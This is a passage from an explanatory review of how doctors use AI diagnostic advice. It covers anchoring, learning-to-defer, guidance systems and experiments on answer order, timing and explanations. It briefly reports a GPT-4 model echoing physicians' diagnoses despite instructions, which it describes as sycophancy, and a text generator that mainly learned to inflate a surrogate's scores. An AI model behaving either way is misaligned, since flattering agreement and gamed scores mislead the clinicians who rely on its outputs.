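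Martin used all 227 radiologists and examined both accuracy and calibration, meaning how closely a radiologist's average confidence matched her accuracy. Less accurate radiologists gained more from AI than equally well-calibrated colleagues who were more accurate. Better calibration also predicted a larger gain, by about half a percentage point per standard deviation among radiologists of equal accuracy. This makes sense, since a doctor who knows when she is likely to be wrong also knows when to take advice. But the link with calibration was not statistically significant in the first design alone, or in a subsample of 140 radiologists, so it is too weak to decide who should have the software.

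### Under-weighting here, over-reliance elsewhere

This experiment conflicts less with the planted-error experiments than the label "automation neglect" suggests, because double counting is itself a way of relying too much on the AI. In three quarters of the readings in the table, anyone who treated the AI's evidence as separate from their own would overestimate its strength or mistake its direction, and the radiologists' errors grew in those readings.

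Agarwal's team also used a different measure from most other studies, comparing beliefs with Bayes' rule instead of counting changed answers. In the earlier example of a program with 85% sensitivity and specificity, suppose the follow-up threshold is 33%. A radiologist with the estimated weights changes her decision only if her own estimate was between about 21% and 43%. A doctor who applied Bayes' rule correctly to separate evidence would change hers if her estimate was between 8% and 74%. When the program is wrong, the second doctor therefore abandons more correct answers, and counting changed answers would make her look more over-reliant, even though her reasoning was correct.

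That arithmetic can't explain the whole difference. Doctors who change their minds only within such a narrow band should seldom be misled. In the mammography experiment, accuracy was between 37 and 60 percentage points lower with wrong suggestions than with right ones. Unless a great many of those mammograms were close calls, the radiologists reading them gave the AI much more weight than 0.26.

This may be because they saw a category, whereas the chest radiologists saw a probability. A doctor can tell from a displayed 45% that the program is unsure, but not from "category 2". Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied how people respond to such labels in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*. They asked 377 US residents for the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21, showed them an AI's verdict of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and let them revise their answers.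 Participants changed their estimates most when the label contradicted a view they held confidently.

The log-odds formula predicts the opposite. With b at 0.26 and d at 1, a flag that raises an estimate of 50% to 61% would raise one of 5% only to about 8%. Kovach and colleagues found that two other models fitted their participants' behaviour better. If doctors respond to labels in the same way, a wrong category could overturn even a confident and correct diagnosis, and an estimate of b obtained with probabilities would be of little use for predicting behaviour in clinics whose software displays labels. This is conjecture, because the participants were not doctors. The experiment also doesn't show that labels caused the pattern, since no participant was shown the AI's answer as a probability.

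The planted errors might also have been more misleading than the mistakes of a real program. CheXpert's errors were not planted, so they provide some direct evidence about the effect of real mistakes. Yu and colleagues found that when CheXpert's prediction was within 20 points of the specialists' average, seeing it reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points. When the prediction was off by more than 80 points, seeing it increased their error by 16.8 points (confidence interval 9.4 to 24.3). All of the predictions that were this far off overstated the probability of disease.

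Real errors therefore mislead radiologists too. The 16.8-point increase is roughly a fifth of the AI's own error, and radiologists' average distance from the AI on the two main findings also shrank by about a fifth. This rough comparison gives no sign that they recognized and discounted the AI's worst mistakes. The studies differ in how often such mistakes occur. The analysis included 371 readings with an error above 80 points and 176,130 with an error below 20, so even serious harm from the worst errors barely changes the average. In the mammography experiment, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong. The frequency of errors explains much of the gap between the studies' overall results, but not why each error seems to have swayed radiologists more in one study than in the other.

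What the doctors knew about the program may also matter. The chest radiologists had seen their program's accuracy figures and 50 typical predictions, while the mammography radiologists had seen theirs make ten correct suggestions in a row. A sensible person would trust the second program more. Nobody has repeated either experiment using the introduction from the other, so the size of this effect is unknown.

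Agarwal and colleagues also estimated b and d for each radiologist and found that they varied, so an average of 0.26 doesn't rule out a minority who over-rely on the AI. Clinical records show an even wider spread. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 389 radiologists whose software marked CT scans as showing or not showing a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Some radiologists rejected half of the software's positive flags, and others accepted nearly all of them. This variation explains how over-reliance and neglect can exist in the same department, but it can't explain why one experiment finds neglect on average and another finds heavy reliance, unless the two recruited different kinds of radiologist.

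The same doctors may also behave differently over time. In the hospitals that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, radiologists rejected 30% of positive flags in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them as carefully. It's impossible to tell which from agreement rates without an independent diagnosis for each scan. Participants in the chest X-ray experiment read X-rays from only 50 or 60 patients each. If deference grows with use, the experiment could have correctly measured how much they neglected the AI's advice and still be a poor guide to radiologists who have worked with the same program for a year.

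## Dividing cases between doctor and model

A hospital that doubts that its doctors can weigh a program's answers correctly can withhold those answers and let the program decide some cases by itself. Computer scientists call the method for choosing those cases learning to defer. Critics argue that deferral causes over-reliance, although it seems to prevent it by leaving the doctor no answer to rely on.

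### How a deferral system learns

A deferral system has a classifier, which can diagnose any case, and a rule that either accepts the classifier's diagnosis or sends the case to a human. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed learning to defer and described a simple rule with two thresholds, like the one in the Danish screening simulation. Under this rule, the model diagnoses cases with very low or very high scores, and those in between go to the doctor.

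Earlier systems passed a case to the doctor whenever the model was unsure. Madras and colleagues pointed out that the doctor might be even less reliable. In their example, a model is poor at recognizing melanomas that lack pigment, but the doctor is worse, so the model should decide despite its uncertainty. A good rule for dividing cases therefore depends on the doctor's error rate as well as the model's, and the system learns this rule from records of doctors' past diagnoses.

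During training, the system is charged for whichever diagnosis it would have used. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the simplest version of this loss for one case as follows:

loss = (1 − r) × (model's error) + r × (doctor's error)

Here r is 0 if the model keeps the case and 1 if it defers, and each error is 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one. The average loss is lowest if the system defers whenever the doctor is at least as likely to be right as the model's best guess. Suppose the model gives a scan a 70% chance of showing pneumonia and a 30% chance of being clear. The scan should go to a doctor if doctors diagnose 80% of such scans correctly, but the model should keep it if they diagnose only 65% correctly.

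It is hard to train a model by counting errors, because a small adjustment to the model usually leaves the count unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag therefore use a smoother loss that treats "defer" as one more possible diagnosis. The model divides 100% between pneumonia, clear and defer. In every training case, putting more weight on the true diagnosis lowers the loss. If the doctor got the case right, putting more weight on "defer" lowers it too. For the scan above, the best division is 39% for pneumonia (0.7/1.8), 17% for clear (0.3/1.8) and 44% for defer (0.8/1.8). "Defer" has the largest share, so the scan goes to the doctor. Mozannar and Sontag proved that minimizing this loss leads to the same decisions as minimizing the count of errors, provided the model is flexible enough.

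They also recommend training the classifier and the rule together. Suppose doctors diagnose one group of patients perfectly and struggle with another, and the model is too simple to fit both groups. A model trained on everyone may do badly on both, but one trained together with the rule can specialize in the patients whom doctors get wrong and defer the rest. The model may then be poor at the deferred cases because its training didn't require it to get them right, so a doctor who asked for its opinion on one could get bad advice.

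### The assumption that the doctor stays the same

These methods use past diagnoses to predict how doctors will perform once the system is running. Madras and colleagues describe the human decision-maker as "a fixed, unknown black-box". In Mozannar and Sontag's loss, the doctor's answer depends on the patient but not on the system, and *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) still defines the expert as "a fixed predictor". But deferral changes a doctor's work. She no longer sees the cases that are easy for the model, and she knows that the model deferred on every case she gets. If this changes her error rate, the rule will send her cases based on past diagnoses that no longer reflect how she performs.

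Recent work has relaxed the assumption to account for fatigue. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a mammography workshop in which 197 radiologists' specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Their system tracks whether the doctor's latest answers were right and defers to her less when she is doing badly. That requires prompt feedback, but a radiologist may wait months to learn whether she was right to clear a scan.

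Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, instead count how many cases the doctor has already handled in a session. In one of their assumed fatigue curves, accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% as she warms up, and then falls towards 70%. Each case deferred to her therefore affects her accuracy on later ones, and a hard scan that would go to her in the morning may stay with the model in the evening. Both teams tested their methods on simulated humans, so the results depend on how well the simulations represent real fatigue.

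Neither method allows for the possibility that a doctor diagnoses differently when she is told that the AI has deferred. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested for such an effect with 198 people recruited online, who looked for animals in photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. The AI had deferred on every photograph. Participants were right 58.4% of the time when they saw no message and 61.9% when a message told them that the AI had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people took the message as a sign that the image was difficult and concentrated harder.

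Clinicians reacted less favourably in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025). The 259 participants decided how to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, the condition used in the team's earlier survey. After three cases without AI, they saw six with a separate prediction for each of the three diseases in that survey. Half of those six included at least one prediction that the researchers had marked as potentially harmful, nearly always because it was wrong. One group saw the potentially harmful predictions, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" instead.

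| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Harmful predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Deferral message instead | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the model's incorrect predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. The overall difference in accuracy between deferral and no AI could be due to chance, but the increase in missed treatments was statistically significant. A poor choice of cases can't explain the increase, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide and so chose better than a real system would.

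Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians read the message as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. Alternatively, the predictions still on the screen may have drawn attention away from the hidden ones. The wildlife task had only one question per photograph, so nothing else competed for attention. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference properly.

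A hospital therefore can't predict the error rate on deferred cases from old records alone. It has to measure how doctors perform when they know the model has deferred.

### What happens to the cases the model keeps

Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023) object to deferral in *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*. They argue that people will come to over-trust the machine's decisions because of anchoring, and that the doctor gets no help with the cases the machine passes on, which tend to be the hardest. In later papers they and their co-authors call this arrangement "separation of responsibilities".

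The first objection doesn't apply to strict deferral, in which the model decides some cases alone. No doctor sees the model's answer in those cases, so it can't anchor her. Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues (2025) themselves write in *MedGellan* that the human remains "totally unaware" when the machine decides. A wrong diagnosis then reaches the patient because nobody checked it, which is a failure of oversight rather than of a doctor's judgement.

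Anchoring becomes possible if a doctor has to sign off the model's decisions. The setup Madras and colleagues describe allows for this, because the human passes along the model's answer whenever the model gives one. Many hospitals would probably want a doctor to sign every report, and a doctor signing hundreds of reports that are nearly all correct has little reason to work through each case from scratch.

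Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans. The model diagnoses 800 of them and gets 24 wrong, an error rate of 3%. It defers the other 200 to a doctor, who gets 40 wrong, an error rate of 20%.

| Who checks the 800 kept scans | Errors left on kept scans | Errors on deferred scans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 24 | 40 | 64 |
| A doctor who catches 70% of errors | about 7 | 40 | about 47 |
| An anchored doctor who catches 20% | about 19 | 40 | about 59 |

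The anchored doctor still leaves fewer errors than no doctor. But she reads 800 scans to correct about five errors, and the scans with the other 19 look checked to everyone else because she signed them. The doctor who catches 70% of the errors corrects one for every 48 scans she reads.

The table assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct diagnosis, which is optimistic. The model is right on 776 of the scans it keeps. If the more critical reviewer wrongly changes 2% of these, she adds about 16 errors, which nearly cancels out the 17 she corrected. An anchored reviewer would make fewer such changes because she makes fewer changes of any kind. A hospital that wants its doctors to be more sceptical of the model needs to know both how many errors they catch and how many they introduce.

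The second objection is right about where most of the errors are. Even if nobody checks the scans the model keeps, 40 of the 64 errors are on scans that a doctor diagnosed without help. If she reacted to the deferral message like some of the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, her error rate could rise from 20% to 25%, which would add ten errors.

When a model defers a hard scan to a doctor, she may need help other than the model's prediction. In Bondi and colleagues' experiment, showing participants the AI's predictions on photographs it had deferred made them less accurate overall. Compared with seeing no information, a correct prediction raised their accuracy by 5.1 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Even without seeing its predictions, people tended to agree with the AI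 when it was right, so its correct predictions could raise their accuracy less than its errors could lower it.

### Guidance instead of a diagnosis

Banerjee, Teso and Passerini propose that the machine should describe what is relevant in a case and leave every diagnosis to the doctor. They call this learning to guide. For a chest X-ray, the guidance might be a short note that the heart looks enlarged and there is a faint shadow at the base of the left lung.

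A program that writes radiology descriptions may leave out what a doctor needs for a diagnosis, and asking doctors to rate thousands of descriptions would be expensive. A method called SLOG needs only a small number of ratings. A text generator describes a set of X-rays, and a doctor scores each description for usefulness. A second model, the surrogate, learns to predict those scores. The generator is then trained both to resemble real reports and to earn high scores from the surrogate. The process repeats, with the surrogate's scores replacing the doctor's for most images.

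The 2023 paper tested only whether the surrogate could predict scores, and those scores came from a formula applied to existing reports, not from doctors. According to the paper, the surrogate's typical error of 0.183 was well within the scores' "variance" of 0.182. If that figure really is a variance, the surrogate explained about four fifths of the variation in scores, but if it is a standard deviation, the surrogate did no better than guessing the average.

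In *Learning To Guide Human Decision Makers With Vision-Language Models*, Banerjee, Teso and colleagues (2024) tested whether the descriptions improved diagnoses, using a neural network in place of a doctor. They scored the diagnoses by F1, which combines precision (the share of reported findings that are real) and recall (another name for sensitivity). F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if both are high. Micro F1 pools all findings, so common ones count for more.

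The simulated doctor reached a micro F1 of 27.4 with SLOG's descriptions, compared with 26.2 with descriptions from the same generator trained without the surrogate. The surrogate's estimate of the descriptions' quality rose far more, from 0.31 to 4.26, which suggests that the generator mainly learned how to earn high scores. The simulated doctor also missed about 70% of the real findings, so it is a poor guide to how a radiologist would use the text.

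MedGellan does not use the extra training. It gives a large language model the note from a patient's arrival in the emergency department, then the radiology report, and asks for a summary to help a physician reach the discharge diagnosis. Other language models stood in for the physician in tests on 1,366 hospital admissions. When Llama 3 70B did so and had to name only broad disease groups, the summary raised recall from 27% to 40% but lowered precision from 72% to 65%, compared with giving it the original note and report.

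Part of that improvement may come from the simulated physician's weakness. The physician did slightly worse with the note and the radiology report than with the note alone, although a human doctor would normally benefit from the report. MedGellan's physician also saw only the guidance, not the records behind it. A doctor in that position can't discover that the guidance left something out. She depends on the machine more than a radiologist who is shown a wrong category but can examine the mammogram herself.

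### ConfGuide and the missing findings

The newest of these systems, ConfGuide, lets the doctor see the image. *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-Generated Guidance* (Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues, 2026) describes its design, which aims to shorten the guidance by discussing only some of the possible findings. A classifier scores a chest X-ray for 14 categories, most of them diseases or abnormalities, and a filter keeps those that score above a threshold. A second AI model, MedGemma, writes two or three sentences for and two or three against each finding on the list, and the doctor decides which are present. Giving both sides is meant to discourage doctors from accepting the flagged findings uncritically.

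The filter's threshold is set by conformal risk control, a statistical method that limits the share of true findings the filter leaves out. The researchers took 202 X-rays with known findings and calculated, for each possible threshold, the share of true findings missing from each image's list. To allow for the small sample, they added one imaginary X-ray on which the filter missed everything, then averaged the shares. They used the strictest threshold that kept this average below a chosen limit. If new X-rays are like these, the expected share of missing findings will also stay below the limit.

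The guarantee allows the filter to leave out an average of up to 45% of an image's true findings, a limit the researchers chose. On the 500 test images, the filter left out an average of 43%. The doctor reviews only the findings on the list, so she can't restore the others. ConfGuide's guidance is shorter largely because the limit allows so many omissions. With a much stricter limit, the filter would have left out about 9% on the calibration images, but the list would have contained an average of 11.6 of the 14 categories instead of 7.3.

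The filter looks somewhat worse when results are averaged per image than when all findings are counted together. It dropped 487 of 1,392 true labels (35%), according to the paper's per-finding figures. Of these, 228 were support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, and 115 were enlargements of the central chest. It kept 96 of 104 pleural effusions (fluid around the lung) and eight of nine cases of pneumothorax (air around the lung). A hospital would want to set the limit separately for each finding, because missing a pneumothorax can be far more dangerous than failing to list a pacemaker.

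Two language models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-VL-8B, played the doctor. With guidance, GPT-4o-mini's micro F1 rose from 47.1 to 50.8 and Qwen's from 42.3 to 48.9. In the baseline, the same models looked at the image without guidance, but they still judged only the findings that had passed the filter. The experiment therefore measured what the written arguments added after filtering. It didn't compare ConfGuide as a whole with letting the doctor read the X-ray with no filter.

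The effect of the arguments varied greatly between findings. They helped GPT-4o-mini recognize 96 pleural effusions instead of 83, but neither model found any of the nine cases of pneumothorax when given the arguments. From the image alone, Qwen had found two of the nine and GPT-4o-mini had found none, so only Qwen did worse with the arguments. Nine cases are too few to support much of a conclusion.

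Pulmonary oedema, or fluid in the lungs, provides better evidence because there were 78 cases. From the image alone, GPT-4o-mini reported oedema about 128 times and was right 63 times. With guidance, it reported oedema about 64 times and was right 31 times, so it made half as many diagnoses but they were no more likely to be right. Qwen's correct diagnoses fell from 63 to 44. Giving the models both sides of the case apparently led them to drop correct and incorrect findings alike.

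### Guidance can also be an anchor

Doctors can often infer the model's diagnosis even when the screen doesn't show one. MedGellan instructs its model not to give a final diagnosis but to highlight the most probable concerns with a level of confidence, and offers "high likelihood of X" as an example. A physician who reads that phrase has effectively received a diagnosis. In ConfGuide, the doctor knows that every finding on the list scored high enough to pass the filter, so she can infer which findings the model rated as likely.

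The simulated doctors may have been following the text of the guidance. From the image alone, GPT-4o-mini recognized 59% of cases of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and Qwen recognized 80%. After reading the guidance, the two models had the same recall and precision, as would be expected if both accepted whatever its arguments favoured. But identical scores don't prove that the models agreed on every image, and language models may give text in their instructions more weight than a radiologist would.

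The best human evidence on partial lists comes from Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, in which missed treatments increased when the AI displayed some predictions and withheld others. ConfGuide's filter creates a similar situation. A doctor who has just worked through seven suspected findings may not think of an eighth, even if the software lets her add one. The experiment is a reason to test ConfGuide for this effect, but it can't predict the effect's size because it tested scores and a deferral message rather than written arguments.

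In theory, guidance has one advantage over a displayed probability, in that it could reduce double counting. If the text mentions a shadow at the base of the left lung, the radiologist can tell whether she has already seen it or overlooked it. This works only if the text describes what produced the classifier's score. In ConfGuide, MedGemma writes the arguments after a different model has scored the image, so the arguments may be unrelated to the score.

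Guidance also takes time to read. ConfGuide lists an average of 7.3 findings per X-ray, with two or three sentences on each side of each finding, so a doctor gets roughly 30 to 45 sentences per X-ray. In the invented example, strict deferral leaves her only 200 of the 1,000 scans to read. With guidance, she must read all 1,000 scans and the text, and the result is better than strict deferral only if she makes fewer than 64 errors.

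### Choosing between separation and guidance

Economists have a good reason to keep the doctor and the model separate. A doctor's reading is most useful when it adds something the model lacks, but she may stop adding it once she sees the model's answer. This is why, in Agarwal and colleagues' calculation, radiologists decided most of their cases without seeing the AI's prediction. Separation also saves the time doctors would spend on cases the model handles well.

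Supporters of guidance also worry that doctors will copy the model's answer, but they would rather change what the doctor sees than take cases away from her. Their position is strongest where errors on the cases the model keeps are serious and a doctor could catch them, and weakest where doctors introduce about as many errors as they correct, because the extra readings then do little to reduce the total. Anchoring alone isn't enough to decide between guidance and strict deferral, since strict deferral avoids it on the cases the model keeps and guidance may not avoid it at all.

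An experiment could compare deferral and guidance directly by randomly assigning doctors to strict deferral, deferral with a doctor's sign-off, guidance, or reading alone. All groups would work on the same cases, and those using AI would have the same underlying model. The researchers would count errors on easy and hard cases separately, weight them by the harm they cause, and record the time taken. They would also need to include some guidance that is wrong or leaves out an important finding, because they couldn't tell whether doctors check the guidance if it were always accurate.

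Screening programmes that already split reading between radiologists and software could provide some of the necessary figures. The figures for guidance have to come from doctors who use it, and so far ConfGuide's pilot has tested two clinicians, who made 15 decisions each.

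## Experiments on order, time and explanations

A hospital that shows its doctors the model's answer on every case can still change when the answer appears, how long doctors have to consider it, and what explanation comes with it. Researchers have tested all three changes as remedies for anchoring. A fair test has to count how often people reject right advice as well as how often they reject wrong advice.

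### Answering before seeing the AI

The simplest remedy is to hide the AI's answer until the doctor has recorded her own, so that it cannot anchor her first reading of the image. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's output as soon as they opened a case. The other eight gave provisional answers, clicked a button to reveal the output, and could then revise their answers. The output showed the AI's confidence in each finding, with a red triangle if it was 60% or more.

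Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 71% of the findings it had flagged, while those who gave their own answers before seeing it reported 65%. The second group revised only 70 of their 10,560 judgements after seeing the output, and changed their answer to match the AI's in about 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with it.

Their provisional answers also provide a rough baseline without AI. The AI flagged about 145 findings across the 40 X-rays, so the eight radiologists made about 1,160 judgements on flagged findings. In 47 of those judgements, they added the finding only after seeing the flag, so they had reported about 61% of flagged findings unaided. Flags therefore raised reporting by about 4 percentage points when radiologists saw them after giving a provisional answer and about 10 points when they saw them before answering, assuming the two groups would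 have performed equally well without AI.

The red triangles allow a sharper test of anchoring, because they appear only at 60% confidence and the evidence for a finding hardly changes between 59% and 60%. Radiologists who saw the output at once reported 20% of findings with a confidence of 55% to 59% and 48% of those with a confidence of 60% to 65%, a rise of 28 points. Some of that rise came from differences between the findings in the two ranges. Radiologists who answered first made nearly all of these judgements before any triangle appeared, and their rate still rose by 15 points, from 25% to 40%. The other 13 points are probably the effect of the triangle. Trust in the AI can hardly justify them, since the screen also showed the exact confidence.

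The order mattered mostly for flagged findings that did not need immediate care, of which the two groups reported 76% and 65%. For findings that did need immediate care, they reported 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists put more effort into the critical findings and paid less attention to the triangles there.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice helped radiologists avoid some of its errors but also made them benefit less from its correct advice. On the findings with the most reliable reference answers, radiologists who answered first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for those who saw its advice immediately. When the AI was right, they were right 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the other group. At those rates, answering first improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI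 was wrong on 6% of findings. The four-point benefit is about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

These radiologists were anchored to their own first answer instead of the AI's, and they could change it only by reopening a finished case. The AI alone was right on 94% of all findings, the radiologists who saw its answers immediately on 91%, and those who answered first on 90%. Both groups would have done better by following the AI more often, at least when measured against the majority opinion of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled each X-ray.

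Answering first took about the same time on average (191 seconds per X-ray, compared with 189), but reading speeds varied so much that a true difference of a minute in either direction would fit the data. The radiologists who answered first still felt slowed down. They rated the AI 2.5 out of 7 for helping them work faster and found it useful on 17% of X-rays, compared with 4.2 and 36% in the other group.

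Seeing the AI's output first may have had one advantage that accuracy does not measure. When radiologists in that group reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 22% of the time, compared with 9% in the group that answered first. These numbers are uncertain because some radiologists never asked for a second opinion. If the pattern is real, radiologists who disagree with the AI after seeing its output first refer more doubtful cases to a colleague.

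### A second opinion that copies the first

A language model complicates the question of order because it can read the physician's answer. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour, using a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. In one group, the model analysed the case before the physician did. In the other, the physician answered first using ordinary references, then pasted the case and her answers into the model. In both groups, the model could produce a table comparing its diagnoses with hers and criticizing each one.

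Two physicians graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each answer came from. Participating physicians averaged 75% before seeing any AI output, 82% when the AI came second and 85% when it came first. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when the AI came first (confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

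The physicians were more willing to revise than the veterinary radiologists. After they saw the AI's second opinion, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The instructions may explain part of the difference, because each physician had to decide explicitly whether to keep or change her answers. The model also discussed her reasoning, whereas the radiologists saw only a percentage and a triangle. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors or report results separately for right and wrong advice, so the trial can't show which order better protects doctors from a mistaken model.

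The model's second opinion was often not independent, even though Everett and colleagues had told it to disregard the physician's answers when listing its own diagnoses. In a sample of 29 cases where the physician went first, the model's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in 29 matched cases where the model went first. Language models tend to agree with their users, partly because developers train them on human ratings that favour agreeable answers.

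If an AI repeats a physician's own diagnoses back to her, she may take them as confirmation and so count her own opinion twice. Nearly all the participants said the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their list of diagnoses. A hospital could avoid this by giving the model only the case, storing its answer, and showing it to the physician after she has committed to her own. Software that reads X-rays does not need this precaution because it never receives the radiologist's opinion.

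Cases took an average of 631 seconds when the AI answered first and 688 seconds when the physician did. Six physicians in the group that answered first had not followed the procedure. Excluding them raised that group's average to 723 seconds, a statistically significant difference of 92 seconds per case from the AI-first group.

### More time for doubtful cases

If people stay close to an AI's answer because adjusting takes effort, more time should help them move away from it. Rastogi and colleagues tested this with the online task that Collins criticized, in which participants predict whether students will pass a course. Forty-seven people each made 36 predictions, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per prediction. The researchers reversed the AI's correct prediction in eight cases that a trained participant should have been able to solve. Participants rejected these errors 48% of the time when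 they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

On the other 28 predictions, they disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time however long they had. Extra time therefore helped them where they knew enough to recognize a mistake, as the effort account predicts, and did not make them more likely to disagree in general.

Few clinics can give every case more than twice as much time, so a second experiment gave some cases more time and others less. Its 479 participants saw three facts about each student that the researchers had withheld from the AI. One group had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence in its prediction was low and 10 seconds when it was high. A second group had the same schedule and also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high. For comparison, a third group had 17.5 seconds for every case.

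The new schedule made little difference by itself. When the AI was both unsure and wrong, participants on the new schedule were right 37.5% of the time, compared with 36.4% for those given equal time on every case. Those on the new schedule who also saw the AI's confidence were right 43.8% of the time. Most of the improvement came with the confidence label, but no group saw the label without the extra time, so it is unclear whether both are necessary. People working without AI got 61.8% of these cases right, so even the best arrangement recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy lost with AI.

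Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group, including the one without AI. Participants with the new schedule but no confidence label agreed less often with the AI's high-confidence predictions, 84% of the time instead of 88%. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that long pauses on low-confidence cases made the AI seem worse than it was. Giving those cases more time also depends on the model's confidence being low when it is likely to be wrong, because people spend the least time on its high-confidence mistakes.

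The participants were not clinicians. The closest clinical evidence is Rosbach and colleagues' experiment with pathologists, which imposed a countdown instead of offering extra time. The countdown moved the pathologists' estimates closer to the AI's but did not increase the number of negative consultations. Together, the two experiments suggest that time pressure increases an AI's influence, but not that a few extra seconds would prevent many diagnostic errors.

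### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes the person reason about the case. In medicine it might be a checklist or a pause before settling on a diagnosis. An explanation of an AI's recommendation can expose a mistake only if someone thinks it through. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people seldom examine each AI recommendation and instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is.

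"To Trust or to Think" tested three forcing functions, which are design features meant to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, identified the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. In one version, people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer. In another, they had to click a button to see the suggestion. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. Other participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately. The simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

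When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion chose the ingredient it named 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people with a forcing function. The share who found the correct ingredient was 8% without a forcing function and 27% with one, still far below the 49% among people without AI. The three versions of the forcing function did not differ significantly.

Overall accuracy in finding the ingredient hardly changed, at 56% with an immediate suggestion and 57% with a forcing function. Since the AI was right for three quarters of the meals, these figures imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when its suggestion was correct. Forcing functions raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong. They would therefore lower overall accuracy if the AI were wrong in less than about a fifth of cases, which should be true of most diagnostic programs.

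People who liked and trusted the system more also did worse when it was wrong, so a hospital that chose software by asking its doctors which version they preferred might pick one that encourages over-reliance. Buçinca and colleagues also warn that forcing functions mainly benefit people who enjoy demanding mental work. That was true for the complete task of finding the ingredient and replacing it. When the AI was wrong, these people's accuracy rose from 2% to 11%, while other participants' accuracy rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. But both groups improved about equally at finding the ingredient.

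Researchers have since tested the first version on clinicians. Qazi and colleagues' trial resembled the version with a button because physicians could choose whether to read ChatGPT's recommendations. Physicians with access to flawed recommendations still scored much lower. The trial did not compare optional with automatic display, so it shows only that making the recommendations optional is not sufficient protection. Teaching doctors to interrupt their own thinking may not be enough either. Bach and colleagues cite a controlled trial by Sherbino and others in which medical students who had learned cognitive forcing strategies made no fewer diagnostic errors.

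### Explanations for lay people and doctors

An explanation is meant to help a doctor judge whether to believe an AI's answer. Heat maps did little to help the hospital clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' survey, but language models can give reasons in ordinary prose. In the preprint *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of presenting an AI's diagnosis of a skin photograph. Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*.

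In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether moles were melanomas or harmless. Each saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right on ten. Their accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the AI, and the gap in accuracy between light and dark skin narrowed from about 3 points to 2. The change in accuracy depended on what appeared with the diagnosis:

| Shown with the AI's diagnosis | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
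|---|---|---|
| Its confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| A heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| A language model's explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The explanations that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, as would happen if they made people follow the AI more often without helping them recognize its mistakes. Following it more often raised accuracy in this experiment because the AI was right on five photographs out of six. If the AI had been wrong more than about 42% of the time, the written explanation would have lowered accuracy compared with showing only the AI's confidence.

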